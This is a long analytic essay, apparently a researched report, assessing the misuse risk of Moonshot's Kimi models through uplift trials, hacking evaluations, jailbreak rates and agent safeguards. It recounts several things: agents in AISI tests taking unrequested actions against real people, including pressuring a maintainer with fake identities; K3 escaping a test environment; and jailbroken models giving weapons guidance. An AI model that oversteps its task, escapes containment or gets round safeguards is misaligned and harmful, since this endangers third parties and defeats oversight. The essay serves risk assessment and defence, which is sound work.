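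A record of the conversation is enough to show that Kimi discussed a subject. Mindgard presumably has such records, and the BBC reported no denial from Moonshot, so the claim that Kimi discussed these subjects is probably true.

An expert has to check an answer to show that it was accurate. Mindgard could not lawfully have made sarin to test what Kimi wrote, but a chemist could have compared the answer with published research. The check would have to cover the whole answer, because the chance of an error grows with each step. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. A skilled reader might notice and correct the mistakes, but a beginner probably wouldn't.

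Garraghan called Kimi's answers "actionable", but Mindgard has not shown that they were accurate. Even accurate instructions might not help someone, who may fail to follow them or could have managed just as well with a search engine. Showing that the answers would help also requires evidence about the people using them.

Mindgard's argument is still a good one about safeguards. If the bookshop's chatbot names the wrong murderer, it hasn't spoiled anyone's book, but its safeguard has still failed, and it may name the right one next time. But we can't tell from the argument how dangerous Kimi's answers were.

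### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with a model than with other sources, such as a web search. Measuring it requires two groups of people, one with the model and one without it.

Suppose a boating club wants to know whether a chatbot helps beginners build canoes. It recruits 200 beginners and randomly assigns 100 to use the chatbot and the internet, and the other 100 to use only the internet. At the end of the summer, the club puts every canoe in the water. In the chatbot group 30 canoes float, compared with 20 in the internet-only group, so the uplift is 1.5-fold (30% divided by 20%). Without the internet-only group, the club would have credited the chatbot with all 30 canoes. If people had chosen their own group, the keener builders might all have ended up in the same one.

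Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set them harmless tasks that need similar skills, or ask them for a written plan and have experts mark it. Laboratory tasks are more realistic but slow and expensive. Written plans are quicker to test, but a plan that experts mark highly can still fail in the laboratory.

Uplift may also increase the danger by less than it increases skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of a large laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. Presumably they expected less than a fivefold rise because skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

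### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran that trial with 153 participants, making it the largest of its kind. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials, which had eight and ten participants.

These volunteers worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). There were 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so although they were beginners at laboratory work, many were not new to science.

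Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. The AI group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. The developers' safety filters were off, so the group was in roughly the same position as someone who had already got past them.

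Both groups received goals and a well-equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial because together they resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

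Active Site's plain-language summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rates for the individual tasks.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
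| All three core tasks | 5% (4 of 77 people) | 7% (5 of 76 people) |

Four people in the AI group finished all the core tasks, compared with five in the other group. This surprised many experts, who had expected the models to help much more.

With so few finishers, chance matters a lot. Two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of finishing to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Active Site planned the trial assuming that about 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

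Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks, which gave an estimated uplift of about 1.4-fold, with a likely range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves a little less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance, but it fits the results for individual steps. When they split the four main tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

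The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make beginners, say, ten times as likely to succeed, but the models could still have given some help.

It also leaves out much of what an attacker would face. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and let people practise each task separately, which made success easier than it would be for someone starting alone. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks or already be a trained biologist.

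### What newer models might change

Kimi K3 came out almost eleven months after the trial ended, and a later analysis suggests that this gap matters. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, an American research institute, to re-examine the AI group's conversations and notebooks.

They looked most closely at the DNA task. In the AI group, 56 people had asked for the right materials, but many had also asked for wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 ended up with materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of those 29. The original count compared the 12 with all 56, which implied a success rate of 21% and made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle.

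Many of the volunteers had therefore failed before their lab skills could matter, partly because the models gave them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift. That is plausible, but producing a virus takes more than better advice, and some of the 27 people who used the wrong materials would surely have failed with the right ones.

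Only a new trial can settle this. Active Site wants to repeat its trial, but no repeat with 2026 models seems to have been published yet. METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, estimated that the first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, though it thinks the next could be faster. Even so, a developer may release several new models between the start of a trial and its results.

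Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial that did use K3. The American developer compared K3 with its own open-weight model, Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, ten using K3 and ten using Beam. An expert marked the plans. Eight of the ten people who used K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten who used Beam. One person who used K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of the K3 group's total.

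Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives beginners material uplift with biological weapons. Its trial can't support that conclusion, because it compared one model with another and had no group with only the internet. Nobody tried any of the plans in a laboratory. Reflection AI also had a commercial interest in showing that Beam was no more dangerous than a rival. The high scorer may have been lucky, unusually able, or good at questioning K3, and a group of ten is too small to tell which. With a weapon that could start an epidemic, one success would matter more than a low average. If K3 refused some requests, its users might have scored higher with a jailbroken copy.

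Models have helped beginners much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio gave 57 beginners biology questions and computer tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. According to a critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so beginners with AI still got most of the answers wrong. The 4.16 figure comes from a statistical model, which is probably why it doesn't equal 17 divided by 5.

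The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this result with Active Site's and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for laboratory work. The comparison is rough, since the two trials used different people and tasks, but it is a reason to be careful with models' high scores on written biology tests. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in such tests no longer provide new information about a model, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. A model can make those gains without making laboratory work easier for beginners.

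### The experts who were alarmed

Several specialists who have read chatbots' answers are more worried than the trials seem to justify. In April 2026, Gabriel J.X. Dance's New York Times article *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* described more than a dozen conversations from scientists who had questioned leading American models. Some of them had done so while testing the models for the developers.

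David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said a chatbot had given him a plan for a biological attack and answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Garraghan described similar behavior in the jailbroken Kimi. One of Google's tools gave another scientist, who stayed anonymous, 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus. The scientist found mistakes in them, but thought they could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

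The newspaper showed the conversations to seven experts, which is more outside checking than anyone has reported for Kimi's answers. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the suggested ways to spread an infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons, thought some of the practical advice could help skilled biologists improve a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus, and compared the task to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together. But he did worry about experienced people using AI.

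The companies disputed the danger. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from giving someone "what they'd need to act". OpenAI argued that one of its model's answers would not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Google's biologists judged that its chats contained only harmless public information, but the company said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions.

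These replies come from companies with an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but Sanderford's distinction is sound. An expert can judge whether an answer is accurate and imagine what a capable person might do with it, but can't tell from the text how many people would succeed. Experts did overestimate how much AI would help Active Site's volunteers. The conversations may also be unrepresentative, because a biologist such as Relman asks better questions than a beginner would.

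Even if the information is already public, a model can still be a real help by finding scattered pieces, explaining them and answering follow-up questions. The companies' replies don't show whether the model adds anything to what is public. Testing that takes an uplift trial, in which both groups have the public information.

No comparable trial has tested skilled people in a laboratory, even though Kuhn and Palacios were thinking mainly of such people. In September, The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported on apparent misuse outside research settings. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had read Anthropic's findings before their release, thought they showed state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models. If he is right, people with expertise consider the models worth trying, but that doesn't show that the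 models helped them.

### Is hands-on skill overrated?

Those who doubt the danger often point to tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A cook can read that dough should feel "right" and still not know what to feel for. If making a weapon depends on such knowledge, a chatbot's text can't supply it.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that this barrier is overrated. They cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. In their view, words can convey most of what a determined person needs. They questioned three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus. They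 concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

Those models are two years old, and the paper is mainly of historical interest as a test of what AI can do. It also tested whether the models' guidance was accurate more than whether it helped, since nobody followed it in a laboratory. Active Site's volunteers had newer models the next year, and few of them finished.

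The reanalysis of that trial complicates the argument. If many volunteers failed because of bad advice, lack of hands-on skill held back fewer of them than it first seemed, which supports Brent and McKelvey's argument about skill. But the bad advice would also be evidence against their claim that models were already reliable guides, at least for beginners who couldn't tell good advice from bad, so their test of the models may be weaker than their argument about skill.

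*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio, separates routine laboratory skills, which people can learn in days or months, from expert judgement, which takes years. It argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only the routine skills. Active Site's results partly support this. More than half of the volunteers without AI learned to grow human cells in eight weeks, with no teacher. But fewer than one in five in either group, with or without AI, managed the DNA task or produced the virus, and an attacker would have to complete every stage. Inexperience still seems to stop most beginners, though it would be rash to rely on that as models improve.

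### Different harms, different tests

All of these trials concern biology, so even a perfect one would not settle whether Kimi's other answers would have worked. An accurate answer about biological weapons or sarin can still leave someone far from having a weapon, because both also require materials, equipment and practical skill, and a mistake may not show until much later, if at all. But the skills differ, so a result about growing cells is only a loose guide to chemistry.

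With malware, the gap is much narrower. A program either runs or fails, often within seconds, and the user can give the model the error message and ask for a correction, so a flawed first answer is much less of an obstacle. Testers can also run a program safely on an isolated computer, which is how NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, could measure K3's hacking directly. Mindgard could have tested any code Kimi gave it the same day.

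Planning a terrorist attack or an assassination relies more on public information and judgement. Anyone can check a fact such as a timetable, so an answer may well be accurate. It is harder to know whether it helps, because the person could have looked up the same facts and researchers couldn't run a realistic trial. Extremism researchers writing for GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, argue that lack of ability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motive, and that AI is starting to make up for missing expertise. If they are right, a model could help by organising public facts into a workable plan. The effect is probably smaller for attacks that never needed much expertise.

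The claim about bringing down aircraft could fall into any of these groups, depending on whether Kimi described a device, software or a plan.

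## What does a model's ability to act add to the danger?

Someone who gets harmful instructions from a chatbot still has to carry them out, whereas an agent can do some of the work itself, at least when it can be done on a computer.

Suppose a traveller types one sentence asking for a way to reach Edinburgh by noon on Friday for under £80. A model without tools can only describe the journey from what it learned in training, and the timetable may have changed since. An agent looks up Friday's trains, finds that engineering work has closed the line, and searches for a coach instead. It fills in the booking form, gets an error message because the date is in the wrong format, corrects it and pays, all without further input from the traveller.

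The agent used information newer than its training and spent real money, but its ability to continue from its own results may matter most. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success. If an agent detects each failure and can retry the step once, its chance of completing each step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing all ten rises from about 35% to about 90%.

This calculation assumes that the agent can tell when a step has failed, which is much easier with a booking form or a program than with a chemical reaction. The ability to act should therefore add the most danger where the claim is about malware, less where it is about planning attacks, and the least where it is about sarin or biological weapons.

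### Four places to stop an agent

Suppose the company behind the booking agent doesn't let children travel alone, and a 12-year-old uses a parent's account to ask for a ticket to Edinburgh.

| Safeguard | How it could stop the booking | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | The model declines to book for a child | The child words the request in a way the training didn't cover |
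| Filter on text | A second model notices signs that the traveller is a child | Nothing in the messages gives away the child's age |
| Permission for each tool | The agent can search timetables freely but needs the parent's approval to pay | The parent approves without reading |
| Check by an outside service | The bank sends a code to the parent's phone | The child has the phone |

A jailbreak targets the model's refusals, and it may also get past a filter that doesn't recognise the wording. It doesn't affect the payment permission or the bank, because ordinary software controls both. A jailbroken model can request a payment, but the software won't make it without the parent's approval.

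Filtering an agent is harder than filtering a chatbot because the filter has to check the agent's tool calls as well as its messages. In an Agent Swarm task with 4,000 tool calls, a filter that wrongly blocked one harmless call in 1,000 would block about four, and fewer than 2% of such tasks would finish without a false alarm. This gives the developer a reason to make the filter less strict, but then it will miss more harmful calls.

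Permissions can limit the damage without any judgement about what the user wants. According to the trade site TechInformed, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends giving agents as little access as possible, using temporary credentials, monitoring what agents do, and deciding in advance who can stop them. The booking agent could have a payment card that works only for transport, has an £80 limit and expires on Friday. Someone who jailbroke the agent could then waste at most £80.

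Asking a person to approve each step is safer still, but nobody will read 4,000 requests carefully. It makes more sense to ask only about steps that are hard to undo, such as payments.

Checks by outside services are useful because they don't depend on the developer. The bank sends its code no matter which model made the booking, even if someone is running downloaded weights without the developer's filters.

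### What could "real-time data" mean?

Fox's most direct reference to Kimi's ability to act was the claim, in WFMD's copy of the article, that Kimi could give information on planning terrorist attacks "using real-time data". The phrase implies that Kimi looked up live information, but neither Fox nor the BBC explained how it used any such data.

Current information makes any plan more reliable. The booking agent avoided a closed railway line because it checked, while a model working from memory would have sent the traveller that way, though the traveller could also have checked. We don't know what Kimi looked up, so we can't tell whether it gave much uplift or just saved someone a few searches.

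This is hard to prevent by checking individual searches. A request for Friday's train times looks the same whoever makes it, and a model that refused to look up timetables would be useless for booking journeys. The harmful purpose appears in the user's original request or in the finished plan, so a filter has to check at least one of these. In K3 Swarm, the orchestrator receives the whole task and collects the results, so it is the natural place for this check.

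If Mindgard ran the test on Moonshot's hosted service, the company's records may show what Kimi searched for.

### Running code and reaching the internet

Mindgard's clearest claim about Kimi's ability to act is that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on "its computing resources" and connect to the internet, which would make it a potential launchpad for cyber-attacks. The firm was confident of this, according to the BBC report that Albanian Daily News reprinted.

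Agents normally run code, so Kimi doing so would not in itself be a failure. For example, a model can add up a long column of figures by writing a short program and having a computer run it, which is more reliable than predicting the total token by token. Developers usually provide a sandbox for this, a computing environment walled off from their other systems. The danger depends on whether Kimi would run harmful code and what that code could reach.

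"Its computing resources" presumably means Moonshot's. If so, Mindgard probably tested K2.6 on a hosted service, even though the weights were public. Code from a downloaded copy would have run on Mindgard's own machines, so there would have been little to report.

An attacker who used Moonshot's machines would get free computing power, and the victim would see an attack coming from Moonshot's network. These advantages are real but probably modest, because criminals can already rent servers, and an attack through Kimi could leave Moonshot with a record of the account and the code. The BBC report doesn't describe a demonstration of such an attack. Judging by the words "confident" and "could", Mindgard seems to have inferred the danger from what K2.6 let its testers do, which is reasonable, since a real attack would have been illegal.

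Moonshot could fix much of this problem without retraining the model, by cutting the sandbox off from the internet or allowing connections only to a short list of sites. A jailbroken model could still write harmful code, but code run in the sandbox couldn't connect to sites Moonshot hadn't approved. If Mindgard is right that the code could connect freely, Moonshot's permissions were too loose, regardless of how well K2.6 refuses harmful requests.

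In a Mindgard test with K3 Swarm, a phone check on new accounts blocked the model, and it output a request for the researchers' help. The model's refusals had already failed, but the check still held because a jailbreak changes only the model's input, and someone else ran the check. Such a check won't stop everyone, since a person can complete it for the model, but it forces that person to take part and may leave a trace of who they are.

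### The British and American tests of K3

The best public evidence of what K3 can do as an agent comes from the July assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, the two government testing bodies. They updated it on 12 August.

K3's safeguards let it attempt both the exploits and the network attack, but it may have refused some requests, since the assessment gives no refusal rate. The testers presumably used a hosted copy, because Moonshot had not yet released the weights when the first results came out, and any filter around that copy did not stop them either. K3's compliance could reflect Moonshot's decision about what it should refuse as much as a failure of its training, because people who defend networks also ask for exploits.

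The official page confirms all the scores in the press accounts except the ExploitBench result for leading American models, which it shows only in a chart. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) put that result at about 76%.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | About 76% |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
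| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 and 7 of 10 |

GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model that the two bodies considered the best open-weight model at hacking as of June 2026.

The Chrome tasks come from ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Models earn credit for partial progress, and TechInformed counts 16 abilities on the scale. K3's 32% is therefore a measure of its progress across the tasks, not the share of browsers it broke into. If all the abilities count equally, K3 showed about five of the 16 in an average task.

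The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can make the target run any code. K3 never achieved this in 41 tasks, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The strongest models achieved it about half the time. In July, K3 could do some of the work of writing a browser exploit but could not complete one.

The simulated network, called The Last Ones, tests whether a model can carry out a long attack. The testers estimated that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. They gave K3 a way into the network and up to 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts. K3 completed an average of 17 steps, but the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so this doesn't mean it was halfway to success.

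One complete attack in ten attempts is a small sample, and K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate can be enough for an attacker, who needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 10% chance, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success. The attempts may not cost much either. AISI, the British partner in the assessment, estimated that a full-length attempt by GLM-5.2 cost about $46, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

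On a real network, though, nine failed attempts would probably attract attention. The Last Ones has no defenders, doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, and was designed with a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" without human help, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. This seems a fair reading of the result, which doesn't show that K3 could attack a well-defended bank.

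The comparison with American models measures ability, not safety, because the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than the others because it is based on ExploitBench alone. The official page attributes the smaller set of tests to K3's "hosting setup", without elaborating.

The assessment doesn't mention Agent Swarm. A swarm might help an attacker search many networks at once, but it would probably add less to a single attack like The Last Ones, where most steps depend on the one before and so can't be done at the same time.

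The assessment also doesn't cover K2.6, the model in Mindgard's launchpad claim. K2.6 was already public in June, when GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking, so it was probably weaker than GLM-5.2 and much weaker than K3. A skilled attacker might have valued a jailbroken K2.6 more for the computer it came with than for its hacking ability.

These tests covered only hacking, so they cannot confirm the claims about chemical, biological or physical attacks. A good score on exploits doesn't show whether a model's chemistry is correct.

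### How other models compare

K3 performed about as well in the simulated network as a leading American model released about five months earlier. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached step 16 on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. By July, K3 could occasionally complete it too, and anyone with enough computing power would soon be able to download K3.

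The strongest models have since succeeded on a harder simulated network than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this network, which has stronger security and no planted route. The two models in the title, both from OpenAI, succeeded in every run they finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI and one of the best models when K3 came out, never succeeded. AISI tested all three with their hacking safeguards off.

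Moonshot's models have improved too. Constantin reported that K3.1 Pro's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81% when Moonshot removed hacking data from its training. That is still far above the 33% its predecessor scored.

K3.1 Pro was further from the top in another test, reported in BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026). K3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 12 of 100 exercises, while the leader, Claude Opus 5, solved 22. BB Arena sells exercises for training AI models, so it has an interest in showing that its own are hard. Even so, the ranking suggests that a model can score 81% on one hacking test and 12% on another.

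### Misuse and agents that exceed their task

In all of Mindgard's findings, a person set out to make the model misbehave. An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. A thief who tells an AI booking agent to pay with a stolen card is misusing it. But if an honest traveller asks for a ticket under £80 and the agent claims a student discount the traveller isn't entitled to, the agent has gone beyond what it was asked to do.

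AISI's *Incident Report* describes a serious case of this in its own tests in July. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents took unrequested action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to complete by legitimate means. AISI found no resulting harm.

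In August 2026, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* reported that K3 had left a test environment but had not tried to breach other companies' websites. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* attributed the escape to a mistake in how the environment was set up.

These cases and Mindgard's both involve AI and hacking, but they call for partly different safeguards. With misuse, the request itself is often a warning sign, and a better-trained model or filter may catch it. When an agent exceeds its task, the request is innocent, so a filter that checks only what the user typed would not flag a request for a cheap ticket to Edinburgh.

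Permissions and outside checks can work in both situations because they apply to what the agent does, whatever the reason. The agent in AISI's worst case failed because the project's maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI called the margin narrow in several of its cases because the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It is now adding finer controls on internet access to its hacking exercises, along with monitoring that can block an agent while it is running.

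## Is Kimi easier to misuse than other models?

Kimi is probably easier to misuse than the best-protected American models, mainly because anyone can download it. It is probably about as easy to misuse as other open-weight models. The comparison with American models is an inference, because no published test seems to compare Kimi's safeguards directly with those of the leading ones. In July, UK AISI and CAISI compared only how well the models could hack, and FAR.AI left Kimi out of its estimates of what a jailbreak costs.

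Garraghan told Fox that Mindgard had also seen these problems in American models and called them a fundamental flaw in the technology. WFMD's reprint of the article gives no test results for those models, but other people's tests support the claim.

### American models have the same weakness

In October 2025, NBC News reported that it had jailbroken several OpenAI models into giving instructions for chemical and biological weapons. *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (Abdullahi, 2025) describes the tests, and Nasni Consultants' copy of the article gives the results.

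| OpenAI model | How people use it | How often the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight, so anyone can download them | 97.2% of 250 harmful requests |
| GPT-5-mini | Hosted service | 49% of attempts |
| GPT-5 | Hosted service | None of 20 attempts |

ChatGPT sometimes switched users to GPT-5-mini when they reached a usage limit, so the same person could get weaker refusals later in the day. GPT-5's perfect score comes from only 20 attempts, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 14%.

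ChatGPT has also given real users harmful answers. On 25 July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked it about making biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer (summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*). Some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Biology and counterterrorism experts who reviewed the exchanges judged some answers "deadly accurate", according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026).

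OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, though American law did not require it to. The company had rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. It lowered that rating in the autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because this would hinder health researchers. That concern is legitimate, but some of ChatGPT's harmful answers may have resulted from a deliberate choice to limit refusals.

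In one respect this is more serious than anything Mindgard reported, because the answers went to customers, some of whom may have meant harm. But OpenAI could find their conversations and suspend their accounts, which Moonshot can't do for people running their own copies of Kimi.

Claude has shown a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who was building malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when a request's purpose was harder to see.

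Other open-weight models have also done badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for harmful help, but its safeguards failed in 98% to 100% of the adversarial tests in FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a test of eight open-weight models by the American technology company Cisco, the highest failure rate was about 93%. Hackread's *Cisco Report Warns of Major Security Gaps in Open-Weight AI Models* attributes that score to a model from Mistral, a French developer.

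Garraghan is right that the weakness isn't unique to Kimi or to China. Developers everywhere use broadly similar training to make models refuse harmful requests, and nobody has found a way to make it cover every possible input.

### Why the risk can still differ

Two models can share a flaw but differ greatly in how much effort it takes to exploit. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time on one model and once in 1,000 attempts on another. Someone who tries it up to 20 times will almost certainly succeed with the first model but has only about a 2% chance with the second. If the second model is on a hosted service, those attempts may also get the person's account suspended.

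FAR.AI's cost estimates show differences of this kind among leading models. FAR.AI found no cheap universal jailbreak for the two most secure models, whereas a few lines of text bypassed K3.1 Pro's safeguards. These results aren't strictly comparable, because a short text can take a long time to find, but they suggest that K3.1 Pro is much cheaper to jailbreak than the other two.

The risk also depends on what a model can do once its safeguards fail. In July, K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking, so a criminal who could jailbreak either would probably have preferred an American one. This gap offers only weak protection, which is getting weaker. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, says that closed models hold the top eight places on one AI model ranking, but that open-weight models are only a few months behind.

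Kimi may therefore be easier to misuse than a model at the top of the ranking, but less dangerous than that model once it is jailbroken. For someone with little money or patience, though, the most useful model is often one that doesn't refuse.

### What changes when anyone can download the model

Someone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters or account bans. They can also remove its refusals, because the same kind of training that made the model likely to refuse can make it unlikely to. For example, someone with a copy of the bookshop's chatbot could retrain it to name the murderer whenever anyone asked, and would then not need a jailbreak.

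Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could defeat the built-in safeguards in all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

People also do this outside research. OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 for extra safety testing, and tested how dangerous a misused copy could become by training the models to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that such copies would not be "substantially" more dangerous than models already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions with weakened or missing refusals have appeared since the release. In January 2026, researchers who looked for open models running on internet servers found hundreds with their safeguards removed, according to Vicens's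 Reuters article *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*. Many of the operators may have had harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction, but their copies would also answer dangerous questions.

OpenAI was sensible to test gpt-oss on the assumption that it would lose its refusals. The test's weakness, as Transformer points out, was that nobody outside the company oversaw it. OpenAI also based its conclusion on a comparison with other models available at the time. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that its model adds little danger.

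Moonshot can't recall the copies of K2.6 and K3 that people have already downloaded, so attackers can keep using them even if it releases a safer model later.

K3 is too large for most individuals to run themselves, which limits the danger a little. They would have to use it through a company such as Together, where Agarwal tested it without Moonshot's filter. Such companies can still add their own filters and suspend customers, but they may care less about misuse than Moonshot does, or know less about it.

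### What Anthropic could do on its own service

A developer can stop misuse on a service it hosts, as Anthropic has done with Claude. According to the CNN journalist McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 includes five cases involving biology. The users got around country restrictions and hid the purpose of their research. Anthropic banned their accounts.

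But Anthropic didn't know whether it had stopped weapons developers or ordinary scientists. In May, one scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application for research on making a virus more harmful. Such research can lead to vaccines, but Anthropic was worried, partly because the work seemed to be meant for a military institute. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone planned to turn the research into a weapon.

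Anthropic banned the accounts anyway, because missing a real weapons project could be far worse than turning away a legitimate scientist. That seems reasonable, although some innocent researchers may have lost access. The decision also depended on information from outside any single request, including who the users were and how they had hidden their identities. A model that reads only the latest message can't use that information, so Anthropic would still have needed investigators even if the model had been better at refusing.

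The scientist could have written the same application with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 on the institute's own computers, where neither Moonshot nor anyone else outside the institute would have seen it or been able to investigate. The lack of a similar report from Moonshot is therefore weak evidence of how often people misuse its models.

Another case in Anthropic's report involved both kinds of model. A customer, probably a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so when Anthropic banned the account, it stopped the customer's engineering work but not the surveillance system.

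Anthropic also sells a closed model and has a commercial interest in showing that closed models are safer. In September, according to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major risk of cyber-attacks because anyone can download and modify it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia would presumably sell chips to many of the people running them, so it has a commercial interest too.

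### Can a developer remove the dangerous knowledge?

Refusals and filters are meant to stop a model from giving out what it has learned. Developers can also keep it from learning the material, which would protect downloaded copies too. If the bookshop removed the last chapter from every novel before training its chatbot, no jailbreak could make the chatbot recall the murderer's name, though it might still work out the answer from the earlier chapters.

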